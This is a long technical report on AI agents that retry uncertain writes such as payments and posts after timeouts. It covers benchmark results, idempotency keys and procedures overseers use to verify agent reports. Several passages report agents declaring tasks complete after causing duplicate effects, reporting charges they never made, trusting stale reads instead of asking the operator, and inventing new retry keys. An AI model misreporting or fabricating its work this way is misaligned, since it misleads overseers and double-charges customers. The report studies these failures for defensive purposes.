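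In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and the request timed out. It listed the account's recent posts, didn't find the announcement, published it again, listed the posts once more and reported the task complete. The first request committed 90 seconds after it was sent, so the announcement appeared twice. With the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra also checked the list and found nothing, but it asked the operator for help, and the announcement appeared only once. Across all late commits, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of writes and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%.

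After a redelivery, the agent has no reason to check the result. An overseer who reads back every important write, including those that reported success, would often catch the extra charge, but too late to prevent it.

After faults in which the write did execute, frontier models duplicated non-idempotent writes more often when they could check for the write than when they couldn't. They duplicated 28% of writes they could check through an always-current read path, 31% of those with a lagging read path, and 13% of those they couldn't check at all. Agents that couldn't check asked the operator in 87% of episodes, whereas those that could check nearly always did so and trusted an empty result, which could not include a request still in flight.

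This shows that an empty read can do harm if it replaces a better source of evidence, but not that services should remove their read paths. The 13% comes from a single tool, publishing on X, and LIMBO's operator looks up the true outcome and always answers honestly. The operator's 15-minute delay is also much longer than the 90 seconds a late commit takes.

A current read path still helps when the only problem is a lost acknowledgement. In episodes where agents read back before resending, they duplicated 0.8% of writes with a current read path and 13.4% with a lagging one. The duplicate rate also rose, from 22% to 34% in 216 matched episodes, when Li deleted every statement about lag and consistency from the tool descriptions.

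Mansoor and colleagues built the read-back into the harness instead of leaving it to the model. After an ambiguous response, their wrapper waits, tests the postcondition, and sends the write again only if the test returns false. At the highest fault level, agents that simply retried duplicated a side effect in 72% of runs on one task and 76% on the other. The wrapper cut both rates to 20%, and at the lowest fault level it eliminated duplicates. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full wrapper, producing duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with the full wrapper's 28%, so most of the benefit came from checking before acting. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the wrapper can still fail when its check reads old data.

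### How much waiting helps

Li also tested whether a longer wait solves the problem. When an agent tried to repeat a write whose outcome was unknown, the harness delayed the repeat until a set period plus the documented lag had passed since the original request. It then checked for the effect and let the repeat through only if the effect was missing. Li ran this with four models, once with every late request committing after 90 seconds and once with delays spread between 40 seconds and 2 hours.

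| Wait before checking | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average episode length with the varied delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 120 seconds | 99% | not tested | not tested |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

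With the fixed delay, success rose from 43% to 99% once the wait exceeded 90 seconds, and longer waits did not improve it further. With the varied delays, 16% of episodes still had a duplicate even when the agent waited an hour. An hour was long enough to cover the delay in 82% of the simulated cases, and in the rest, only the agents that never repeated the write avoided a duplicate.

The delays in the second test were log-uniform, which means that a delay is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 minutes as between 30 and 60. Li chose this distribution to represent a long tail and did not measure it on real services, so the 84% is not an estimate for any particular payment company. Still, on any service with no upper limit on its delays, a fixed wait will sometimes be too short.

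Li's harness checked only once, at the end of the wait. An overseer can shorten the wait by polling, which means repeating the read at intervals and stopping once the effect appears. With log-uniform delays from 40 seconds to 2 hours, an overseer who polled constantly and gave up after an hour would wait an average of about 19 minutes for a real charge, instead of 60. For a charge that never happened, the overseer would still wait the full hour.

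### The chance that a missing effect will never appear

An overseer who has waited for a while without a result needs to know how suspicious to be. Bayes' rule gives the answer from two quantities. Let *q* be the share of reported effects that will never appear, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of real effects that are visible by time *t* after the harness sent the request. Effects that will never appear always give an empty read. Real effects give one at time *t* only if they are among the 1 − *F*(*t*) that are still missing. After an empty read at time *t*, therefore:

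P(never appears) = *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *F*(*t*))).

As an illustration, take *q* = 5% and LIMBO's log-uniform delays, with a read path that has no further lag. For *t* in seconds between 40 and 7,200,

*F*(*t*) = ln(*t*/40) / ln(7,200/40).

Of 1,000 reported charges, 950 are real and 50 will never appear. After 5 minutes, *F* is 39%, so about 581 of the real charges are still missing. If a read finds no charge at that point, the chance that it will never appear is 50/631, or about 8%. After an hour, *F* is 87% and about 127 real charges are still missing, which raises the chance to 50/177, or about 28%. A charge that is still missing after an hour is therefore more likely to be late than never to appear.

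If 99% of real charges appear within 120 seconds, only 9.5 of the 950 are still missing after two minutes, and the chance that a missing charge never happened rises to 50/59.5, or 84%. A charge's absence after two minutes on a fast, predictable service is therefore stronger evidence of failure than its absence after an hour on a slow, erratic one.

The result also depends heavily on *q*:

| Share that never appear (*q*) | Varied delays, after 5 minutes | Varied delays, after 1 hour | Varied delays, after 1 hour 50 minutes | 120-second bound that holds 99% of the time, once it has passed |
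|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 38% | 50% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| 20% | 29% | 65% | 94% | 96% |

A company can estimate *q* from its own history as the share of past reports for which no effect ever appeared. It should calculate this share separately for each tool and each model. Advani's figure of roughly one false success claim in nine can't replace this estimate, because it includes wrong actions that did leave an effect.

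When repeated reads find no charge, the latest read provides almost all the evidence. If the charge is missing after five minutes, it was almost certainly missing after one, two and three minutes as well. The formula therefore uses only the time of the latest read. A model that counts ten empty reads as ten independent pieces of evidence can easily overestimate how strongly they show that the charge didn't go through.

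### Inventions, losses and mismatches

"Never appears" covers both invented charges and lost requests, and only the call record can separate the two.

Suppose that of the 50 charges that never appear, the agent invented 40 and the other 10 were lost requests. If the harness log has an entry for the charge, the agent did not invent it. Once the two-minute bound has passed, that leaves 10 lost requests and 9.5 slow ones, so the chance that the charge will never appear is 51% instead of 84%. The agent is not to blame whether the request was lost or slow. Lost requests are more common among calls whose recorded response is a timeout than among all calls, so the overseer should estimate *q* separately for timeouts.

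A search can also miss an effect that exists. If the agent charged C-240 instead of C-204, a search for C-204's charges will stay empty however long the overseer waits. Before deciding that a charge is missing, the overseer should run one wider search, for example for every $480 charge in the hour after the request.

### Measuring how quickly effects appear

The formula is only as accurate as the curve *F*(*t*). Researchers have studied one part of that curve, the lag after a commit. *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) defines *t*-visibility as the probability that a read starting *t* seconds after a commit returns the new value or a newer one. The paper covers databases that send each write to all *N* copies but don't wait for all of them to reply.

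If *c* of the *N* copies have received a change and a read consults *R* of them at random, the chance that it misses the change is

C(*N* − *c*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With three copies and *R* = 1, a read misses two times in three when one copy has the change, one time in three when two have it, and never when all three do. The lag therefore depends on how quickly the change reaches the slowest copies.

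Bailis and colleagues simulated this race with four delays for each copy: the time for the write to arrive, for its acknowledgement to return, for the read request to arrive, and for the answer to return. A read is out of date if every answer it uses comes from a copy that the read reached before the write did. They checked the simulation against a real Cassandra database on three servers, and its predictions were off by 0.28 percentage points on average. They then used delay statistics from LinkedIn and Yammer, with three copies and reads and writes that each waited for one reply:

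| System | Current reads immediately after a commit | Wait until 99.9% of reads are current |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 milliseconds |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 milliseconds |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 milliseconds |

Right after a write committed, a read at Yammer was far more likely to return it than a read from LinkedIn's spinning disks, but Yammer took 30 times as long to reach 99.9% because a few of its writes were very slow. An overseer who measured only the typical lag would set the deadline for Yammer much too early. These figures describe normal operation, without crashed machines, and exclude the time before the write commits. They also cover only reads of the database itself. A separate search index can be much slower to update, and Stripe's can lag by up to a minute.

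For most tools, the overseer has to measure *F*(*t*) directly by making test writes and polling until each one appears. The polling interval can distort the measured delay. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon a note that one agent saved in a shared memory service became visible to others. Checking in batches suggested a delay of tens of seconds, but polling for each note at short intervals showed that the delay was about the time of a single search. If one read finds nothing and the next, 30 seconds later, finds the effect, the overseer knows only that it appeared between the two reads, and should record both times.

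Detecting rare delays takes many test writes. If 1% of charges took longer than two minutes to appear, the chance that none of 300 test charges would do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A company therefore needs about 300 test charges, all visible within two minutes, to be reasonably confident that at least 99% of charges appear in that time. Tests run during a quiet period still can't measure the delay during an outage. The overseer can also search for another recent charge that it has already confirmed by number. If that charge is missing too, the index is behind, and the empty result for C-204 is weak evidence that no charge was made.

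### Suspicion that grows with silence

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with computers that stop responding, which may have crashed or may just be slow. A program called a failure detector has to assume one or the other. Each computer regularly sends a short "still alive" message, known as a heartbeat, and a traditional detector declares the computer dead if no heartbeat arrives within a fixed time.

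Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replaced this yes-or-no answer with a level of suspicion that rises while the silence lasts. The detector records the intervals between recent heartbeats, fits a distribution *F* to them, and computes

φ(*t*) = −log₁₀(1 − *F*(*t*)),

where *t* is the time since the last heartbeat. A program that acts when φ reaches 1 will be wrong about 10% of the time, according to Hayashibara and colleagues, and one that waits for φ = 2 about 1% of the time.

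The same quantity fits inside the overseer's formula. Written as odds, the formula becomes

odds of "never appears" = *q*/(1 − *q*) × 10^φ(*t*).

Each additional unit of φ multiplies the odds that the charge is truly absent by ten, starting from the overseer's odds before looking. The two-minute bound that holds 99% of the time corresponds to φ = 2. If a charge is still missing after two minutes, the chance that it is truly absent is 84%, rather than 99%, with *q* = 5%, and 50% with *q* = 1%.

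Each program that uses the detector chooses its own threshold, and it can use more than one. In Hayashibara and colleagues' example, a main computer hands out jobs to others. It stops sending new jobs to a silent machine at a low level of suspicion, reassigns that machine's unfinished jobs at a moderate level, and removes the machine from its list only at a high level. An overseer can similarly hold back C-204's receipt after a short silence and alert a colleague after a longer one.

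In their experiment, a computer in Switzerland sent about ten heartbeats a second to one in Japan for a week. Neither computer failed, but the longest run of lost messages lasted about two minutes. The detector assumes that the intervals between heartbeats follow a normal distribution, under which such a long silence from a working machine is practically impossible. Overseers should use the lags they have measured, including the worst ones, instead of fitting a simple distribution to the typical ones.

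There may be no single best way to make the estimate. In *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) compared 13 failure detectors on real network traffic and found none that was best in every setting. When the detectors had up to half a second to detect a crash, the one that most often performed best used both a short and a long history, so it could react to sudden changes while still accounting for normal conditions. An overseer could likewise estimate the lag from the past hour and from the past month, and set deadlines by the longer estimate.

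### A polling procedure with four verdicts

An overseer can turn all this into a fixed procedure for each write. The verifier's three answers stay the same, but "unknown" splits in two, depending on whether the effect is late:

| Verdict | When it applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A read has returned the effect with its identifier and expected values | Rely on it, and count matching effects again at the deadline |
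| Pending | No match yet, and the deadline has not passed | Keep polling, and hold back steps that depend on the effect |
| Overdue | No match by the deadline, but the effect could still appear | Alert a person and keep polling less often |
| Refuted | The evidence rules out the effect both now and later, or contradicts the postcondition | Treat the report as false |

The procedure has five steps:

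1. **Check the call record.** If a complete log has no entry, the report is refuted without any polling. If the log contains a success response with a charge number, retrieve the charge by that number.
2. **Choose the most current read path.** Stripe's *Search* advises developers to use its list functions right after a write, because the search delay does not affect them. Chargebee's lists, by contrast, may omit recent writes, so the overseer has to look this up for each service.
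3. **Set the deadline.** After a success response, allow for the visibility lag, starting when the response arrived. After a timeout, add the limit on in-flight time. If the service documents no limit, use the time by which 99% of real effects have appeared in past measurements.
4. **Poll at growing intervals.** AWS recommends starting with a wait of a couple of seconds and increasing it gradually to a few minutes.
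5. **Read once more at the deadline.** If an effect has already appeared, this read looks for duplicates. If none has, the verdict changes to overdue.

An agent that doubles its wait after each read, from 2 seconds up to a maximum of 5 minutes, makes about 19 reads in the first hour, compared with 1,800 if it polled every 2 seconds. This matters to a company with many agents because Stripe allows 20 searches a second across all its search functions.

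Stripe's search can select payments by an outdated copy of their status, even though it displays their current status in the results. A search for "succeeded" could therefore miss a payment that has just succeeded. It is safer to search for the operation identifier alone and check the status in the returned record.

The verdict "refuted" needs more than silence. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a formal test for retrying without a key. If *W* is the set of situations that fit the evidence, the retry is justified only if

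for every *w* in *W*: Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*).

In every remaining situation, the original attempt must be over and must have left no effect. The same test works for refuting a charge. A final refusal passes, as does an empty read of all committed charges after a guaranteed in-flight limit. A status query also passes if it returns "not executed" only after the service has permanently abandoned the request. The formula's 84% does not pass, and neither would 99%. A high probability is a good reason to alert someone, but if the overseer treats it as proof and orders a new charge, some customers will be charged twice.

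A program should assign the verdicts, not a model, because details that have no bearing on whether a customer has paid can change a model's choice. Liu and colleagues gave two OpenAI models a timeout followed by an inconclusive "not found" and asked them to choose an action from a list. The models chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when retrying was listed first.

For C-204, suppose the harness sent the charge at 12:00:00 and gave up at 12:00:30, and the service documents no in-flight limit. In past measurements, 99% of real charges appeared within two minutes of sending. The overseer's checks might go like this:

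- **12:00:30** The log has an entry and a timeout, so the agent did not invent the call. The first read is empty, and the charge is pending.
- **12:00:32 to 12:01:32** Five more reads, at growing intervals, are also empty.
- **12:02:00** The read at the deadline is empty. The charge is overdue, and the overseer tells a colleague in billing.
- **12:41:00** A read returns one charge with the identifier inv-8841-charge. The charge is confirmed.

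If the overseer had recorded "failed" at 12:02 and ordered a new charge without a key, C-204 would have paid $960 by 12:41. Even now the overseer can't completely rule out a second copy of the request, because the service sets no limit on how late one may arrive. A later read or a webhook would reveal it.

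## Repeating an uncertain action safely with idempotency keys

When the request to charge C-204 times out, the overseer can wait a few seconds and send the same request again with the same idempotency key, provided the harness included one the first time. If the payment service hasn't made the charge yet, it does so now. Otherwise, it returns its original response. Either way, C-204 pays $480 once, and nobody has to find out first whether the original request arrived. This is quicker than continuing to search for the charge, which may take an hour and still not show whether it was made.

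### What the service does with a key

The harness sends the key in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request. Stripe calls this header `Idempotency-Key`. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* describe what happens next. For a $480 charge with the key `inv-8841-charge`, the steps are:

1. **First request.** The service looks up the key, doesn't find it, and starts to make the charge. It has to look up and reserve the key in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both find the key unused and both charge the card.
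2. **Stored result.** Once the charge has begun to run, Stripe saves the status code and body of its response under the key, even if the response is an error.
3. **Repeat.** A second request with the same key and contents gets the saved response and causes no new charge. The response carries an extra header, `Idempotent-Replayed: true`.
4. **Same key, different contents.** If the second request asks for $840, Stripe notices the difference and returns an error. Amazon's EC2 does the same with its *clientToken* and calls the error IdempotentParameterMismatch.
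5. **Repeat during the first request.** Stripe returns code 409, for a conflict. The harness should wait and try again with the same key, because a new key could start a second charge.
6. **Expiry.** Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. After that, the same request counts as new, and C-204 can pay twice.

Stripe saves nothing if it rejects a request before running it, for example because a parameter is invalid or the company has sent too many requests. The harness can then fix the problem and reuse the same key.

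Services differ considerably in steps 2 and 6. Stripe has two sets of rules because the newer part of its interface, described in its *API v2 overview*, handles repeats differently. Whop, an online marketplace, stores only successful responses. Chargebee has by far the shortest window of the three companies.

| Service | How long a key works | What a repeat gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, API v1 | At least 24 hours | The saved first response, including an error |
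| Stripe, API v2 | 30 days | After a success, an updated response; after a failure, a new attempt |
| Whop | 24 hours after a success | An exact copy of the first response |
| Chargebee | 30 minutes | Treatment as a replay of the original request |

Repeating a request an hour after a timeout is still safe on Stripe but could create a duplicate on Chargebee. Zhu and colleagues' recovery planner accounts for key expiry when it checks whether to allow an action. Stripe advises developers to stop repeating an unresolved v1 request after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one. It tells them to look for the charge another way and, if that fails, to contact Stripe's support before trying again.

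### When the saved answer is an error

Stripe tells developers to treat the outcome of a general server error (code 500) as unknown, because the charge may have gone through before the error occurred. In API v1, Stripe saves the 500 like any other response and returns it for every repeat with the same key. A harness that counts five identical errors as five failed charges might then try a new key. But Stripe ran the original request only once, and the new key could charge C-204 a second time.

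After an incident, Stripe tries to repair failed operations and sends webhooks for anything it creates, but a retry with the same idempotency key still returns the saved 500. The harness can therefore detect the charge only through a webhook or a read. This is another reason to put the operation identifier in the charge's metadata, which both include.

Stripe also saves the result of a declined payment, so repeating the request with the same key returns the same decline. If the customer offers another card, the request changes and the old key can't be reused. The harness should confirm that the original attempt is over, then treat the new card as a new operation with its own key, such as `inv-8841-charge-2`. The final number should go up only when someone decides to make a new attempt, never because of a timeout.

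### A common header that is not yet a standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has been working on a shared definition of idempotency keys for HTTP requests. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) is still a working-group draft; its eighth revision is dated 22 October and expires in April 2027. The draft recommends status code 422 when a key is reused with different contents and 409 when a repeat arrives before the first request has finished. It requires services to publish any expiry rule for keys, but it does not define a way to mark a response as a replay.

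For now, developers have to learn how each service accepts the key. Adyen and Worldpay use the same header name as Stripe, PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't rely on the header without knowing beforehand that the service supports it. A service that doesn't support it may ignore it and charge the card every time. A developer can check in a test account by sending one request twice with the same key and counting the charges. Sending both at the same moment is also a useful test, since a service may handle a later repeat correctly but fail on simultaneous requests.

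Jena and colleagues recommend random keys, because an attacker who guesses a key on a badly built service might retrieve another customer's saved response. The key `inv-8841-charge` is easy to guess. Stripe accepts keys derived from identifiers such as a shopping cart's number, but a cautious developer can generate a random key and store it next to the operation identifier.

### Why a key works where checking cannot

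Li proved that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one charge if a timed-out request may still commit later. Proposition 2 in the same study shows that an agent can achieve exactly one effect by resending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. This works if the service acts on each key at most once and returns the original outcome for repeats, and if an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped. The result holds whether the first request was absent, committed, late, partial or duplicated.

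Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a late original and any duplicates the network delivers, so at most one copy has an effect. The agent keeps retrying until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one copy has an effect, and the action therefore takes effect exactly once.

In the earlier example, the agent resends the charge at 12:10, two minutes before the original commits. If both requests carry the key `inv-8841-charge`, the service already has that key in its records when the original arrives, so C-204 pays only once.

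Real services and harnesses can break the conditions in several ways:

- **The original had no key.** A key that the agent adds on the second attempt does nothing about the first.
- **A copy outlives the key.** Suppose a queue inside the billing company holds the original request for two days. The repeat has made the charge, Stripe may have deleted the key, and the original then charges the card again.
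- **The service doesn't reserve the key in one step.** Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, includes checks that separate services with this protection from those where a delayed commit can slip past it.
- **No acknowledgement ever comes.** If Stripe has saved a 500, the agent could repeat the request all day. The "at most one" half of the proof still holds, but the "at least one" half fails.
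- **A batch doesn't resume.** If a batch of ten charges stopped after five and the service only returns the saved error, five customers remain uncharged.

### LIMBO with a key on every write

Eleven kinds of write in LIMBO are unsafe to repeat, and only two of them accept a key in the ordinary setup. Li added an optional key to all eleven, described it in the tools' documentation, and changed nothing else. Four models attempted the same tasks with the same faults. The table shows how often a write took effect too many times. In the last column, the harness also attached keys automatically, as part of a set of safeguards that Li calls the guard.

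| Fault | Ordinary setup | Keys available | Keys available, with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Executed, but returned a server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Batch partly done | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The drop in duplicates under redelivery matters most to an overseer, because checking afterwards can't prevent duplicates that the network creates. An idempotency key works here because the network copies it along with the request.

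Agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault. Li traced every failure in the rest of the late commits to the key. In 432 cases the agent resent the write with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the write took effect twice because the service treats a new key as a different charge.

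Keys also outperformed the alternatives. Under LIMBO's varied delays, keys with the guard produced exactly one effect in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half, while waiting an hour did so in 84%. Li tested a harness with advance information about which in-flight requests would commit. Across all the faults in the ordinary setup, keys with the guard reached 99%. The harness reached only 87% because it couldn't stop the network from delivering a keyless request twice.

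The simulated services enforce keys perfectly, so the percentages are a best case. The result does seem to hold across harnesses. When Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol without keys in four harnesses, between 35% and 37% of faulted writes were duplicates, and adding keys reduced that to zero.

### What to build the key from

An idempotency key must be the same for every attempt at one intended charge and different for each new intended charge. Most ways of generating the key fail one of these requirements.

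*Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends building the idempotency key from the workflow, using an identifier for the run and the step number. Hashing the request is an obvious alternative because identical requests get identical keys, but the post points out that this fails in two ways with a language model. The model may reword the memo on a charge when it retries, which changes the hash, and the customer is charged twice. Or it may deliberately run the same query twice, and the service merges the two.

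Mansoor and colleagues add the time to the hash:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time bucket).

The bucket is a fixed period, such as five minutes, that keeps next month's identical charge from getting this month's key. Suppose the harness sends the C-204 charge at 12:04:50, the request times out, and the harness recomputes the key at 12:05:20. The retry falls in the next bucket and gets a different key, so the service makes a second charge. If requests start at random times and a retry follows 30 seconds later, this happens to 10% of them (30/300). One-hour buckets would cut that to about 0.8%, but the service would then treat two separate $480 charges to the same customer within the same hour as one if their contents matched, and the company would lose $480.

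Mansoor and colleagues' procedure computes the key once and reuses it when it retries, so the boundary causes no problem there. The boundary becomes a problem when the harness crashes and starts over, or when the model calls the tool again after a reported failure.

Stripe's software libraries have a similar gap. They can generate a random key and reuse it for their own automatic retries, but when a model calls the charge tool a second time, it starts a new library call with a new key. Stripe tells developers whose programs retry across separate calls or restarts to create and store the key themselves.

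| Key built from | One charge gets two keys if | Two charges get one key if |
|---|---|---|
| The request's contents | The model rewords something | Both have the same contents |
| Contents and time bucket | The model rewords something, or the retry crosses a boundary | Both have the same contents and fall in one bucket |
| A random value for each call | The model calls the tool again | Practically never |
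| Workflow run and step | Someone restarts the job as a new run, or the agent changes its plan | Two charges share a step |
| Invoice and purpose | Two programs name the purpose differently | The invoice calls for two charges |

For billing, the last row is usually the best choice, because the invoice exists before the agent starts and doesn't change if the agent crashes, replans or hands the job to another agent. The harness should compute and store the key, such as `inv-8841-charge`, before sending the first request, and should overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry. Li also recommends one fixed key per intended effect.

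If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, attaching a stable identifier to each item can still help the harness recognise its own work. Teaching slides from UT Austin suggest hiding a marker in the text of a proposed code change and giving an email its own Message-ID. Before retrying, the harness searches for the marker. If it finds a matching item, it uses that item instead of creating another, but it stops if the item's details differ from what it expected. Searching by title is less reliable because an earlier, abandoned attempt may have the same title. The service doesn't reject duplicate markers, so the harness can still repeat the action if the search results are out of date.

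### Checking first and then repeating

Mansoor and colleagues combine a key with a check. Their wrapper works like this:

1. Send the action with the key *k*.
2. If the response is a clear success or a clear failure, return it.
3. If the response is ambiguous, wait, then run the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns true, return success. If it returns unknown, start another round. If it returns false, send the action again with *k*.
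5. After the last permitted round, return failure.

Step 5 has a flaw. Mansoor and colleagues allowed one retry in their experiments. With that limit, the published procedure sends the action again and ends without reading the reply, so it returns "failure" even if the second attempt worked. An agent that believes this result may well try a third time. The published success rates wouldn't show the error because they come from the final state of the simulated world. The wrapper could run the verifier once more at the end and return "unknown" if the outcome was still uncertain.

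The main experiment had 300 runs, 25 for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods, all using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. On the customer-activation task at the highest fault level, the wrapper cut duplicates from 72% to 20% and raised task success from 64% to 100%. Mansoor and colleagues had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the 72% is the duplicate rate under blind repetition. A current model without those instructions would probably do better. Li tested a similar wrapper without keys in LIMBO, and it made little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved exactly one effect in 77% of faulted episodes with or without the wrapper, because the model was already checking.

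The remaining 20% is odd if the keys were working. A service that enforces a stable key can't produce duplicates when the wrapper retries, so presumably either the simulated tools didn't enforce the key or some calls used a different one.

The version that checks but never resends the action succeeded at least as often as the full wrapper. On the customer task at the middle fault level, it succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retries. Mansoor and colleagues attribute this to retries, which can repair a real failure but also create another opportunity for a fault to occur.

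The check itself can cause a duplicate if it reads old data:

- **12:00:01** The service commits the C-204 charge, but the acknowledgement gets lost.
- **12:00:05** The verifier searches an index that doesn't have the charge yet, and returns false.
- **12:00:06** The wrapper sends the charge again.

The last step is harmless if the service enforces the key, but otherwise C-204 pays $960. The verifier should have returned "unknown". A developer can introduce this mistake without changing the verifier's logic. Stripe's main lists are immediately up to date in API v1, but lists in API v2 lag by default, so a check that was sound with v1 can return stale answers after a switch to v2.

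Checking before repeating an action is still useful because it can avoid an unnecessary request and catch a wrong amount, but it can't replace the idempotency key.

### A safeguard that made a model less careful

Besides attaching keys, Li's guard checks for the effect before allowing a repeat, checks again after the documented lag, and blocks repeats of writes that can't be checked. When an outcome is unknown, it also adds a note for the model that the outcome is unknown and that the harness will verify before any identical retry.

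For GPT-6 Sol, that last promise made the results worse. In the ordinary setup, where most writes have no key, adding the guard reduced the share of late-commit episodes in which the model asked the human operator for help from 12% to 3%. The share in which it checked and then repeated the write rose from 59% to 88%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The guard's check couldn't detect a request still in flight any better than the model's own check could, so the model had replaced the only strategy that worked, asking someone, with a check that couldn't work. Li suggests that a harness should attach keys silently, or report the uncertainty without offering to resolve it.

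The guard did help the weakest of the four models, Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, raising the share of faulted episodes with exactly one effect from 59% to 76%.

Automatic retries below the model are worse. Many software libraries resend a timed-out request several times by default, without notifying the program that called them. When Li added up to three such retries without automatic keys, the share of episodes with exactly one effect fell from 72% to 50%. The library had resent writes whose acknowledgements were lost, creating duplicates before the model received any response. Developers should switch off these retries for any write without a key.

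### How models decide whether to retry

How often models retry blindly seems to depend on the test. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) uses 81 software engineering templates to create pairs of simulated worlds, one where a timed-out write committed and one where it didn't. According to Li, the five models Sun tested retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 episodes, and in only 60 of those they called a designated checking tool before repeating the operation. This is a rough count based on the tools' names, and it can't show whether agents in the other 250 episodes repeated the operation blindly or stopped.

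The stronger models in LIMBO usually checked whether an action had taken effect, but Li had ended every task with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve and from 58% to 71% on late commits. A company can easily add the sentence, but it doesn't solve the problem.

RetryBench, the test by Liu and colleagues, scores whether a retry was justified as well as how it turned out. Their rule allows a retry *a* under a tool contract *c* if

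ProtectedReplay(*a*, *c*) or, for every *w* in *W*: Terminal(*w*) and EffectFree(*w*).

The second half is the same test as for refuting a charge. The first half covers keys. It holds if the retry uses the original key for the same operation and contents, and the service still enforces that key. An agent therefore needs either a valid key or proof that nothing happened and nothing will. Suppose a timeout is followed by a read that finds nothing:

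| Agent's choice | Original never ran | Original still in flight | Original committed, read out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 charge | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Retry with another key or none | 1 charge | 2 charges | 2 charges |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | 0 charges | 1 charge | 1 charge |

An agent that retries without a key and gets the outcome in the first column is lucky, but it would still get full marks on a test that checks only the result.

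Liu and colleagues then tested whether models choose the first row when they can. The prompt explained how the keys worked and gave the original key. Some versions also showed a second, useless key. When the prompt called this key a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the useless key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", Luna chose correctly in 39 of 40. With three more phrasings of each kind, Luna chose correctly in 27 of 120 decisions for the first kind and 113 of 120 for the second. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time in the original test.

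The finding covers one model and four software tasks, and the label "recovery key" makes the mistake easy to make. But an agent that reads logs could easily find another operation's key with a similarly helpful-looking label, so it is safer if the model never handles keys.

Instructions can also greatly improve recovery. Retinraj found that when a timed-out write had never happened, models recovered validly in only 39 of 576 episodes under the original wording of the task, but in all 576 after a clarification that defined the intended effect and gave a recipe for recovery. The recipe alone was enough in all 288 episodes that tested it, and the definition alone in 276.

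### Repeating a request to test the agent's report

Because Stripe marks replays, the overseer can learn something about what happened earlier by sending the charge again. Suppose at 12:10 they have the harness send a $480 charge for C-204 with the key `inv-8841-charge` and values taken from the invoice.

| Response | What it shows about the first request | What the repeat did |
|---|---|---|
| Success, marked as a replay | Stripe had already made the charge | Nothing |
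| Success, no marker | Stripe had no saved result under this key | Charged $480 |
| Error, marked as a replay | Stripe had run the request; a decline means no charge, a 500 leaves it unknown | Nothing |
| Conflict (409) | It is probably still running | Nothing |
| Error for different contents | A request with this key had other values, such as $840 | Nothing |

The first row confirms the agent's claim that it charged the card. The last row reveals a charge for the wrong amount without any search.

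The second row is difficult to interpret because three cases give the same response. If the agent invented the charge, the key was new to Stripe and the test has just charged C-204 for the first time, so "I charged customer C-204 $480" was false at 12:09 but true at 12:10. Stripe also responds this way if the original request was lost, or if it is still in transit and will later count as the repeat. The harness log has to show which case occurred. Before the test, it should also confirm that the first request carried this key, because if that request used another key or none, the test charges C-204 twice.

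A replay can therefore repair a fabricated success and also hide it. Suppose an agent reports 1,000 charges, but it invented 40 of them and the requests for another 10 were lost. If the harness repeats the 50 missing charges and records only that each charge now exists, all 1,000 reports look true and the measured rate of invented charges is zero. If it also records whether each response carried the marker, it can identify the 50 charges as new, and the log of first calls shows that 40 of them had no earlier request. Retinraj's audit of 12 recorded runs shows a similar effect. Ten runs seemed complete when judged only by whether the goal existed, but only eight did when the audit also considered harmful recovery actions.

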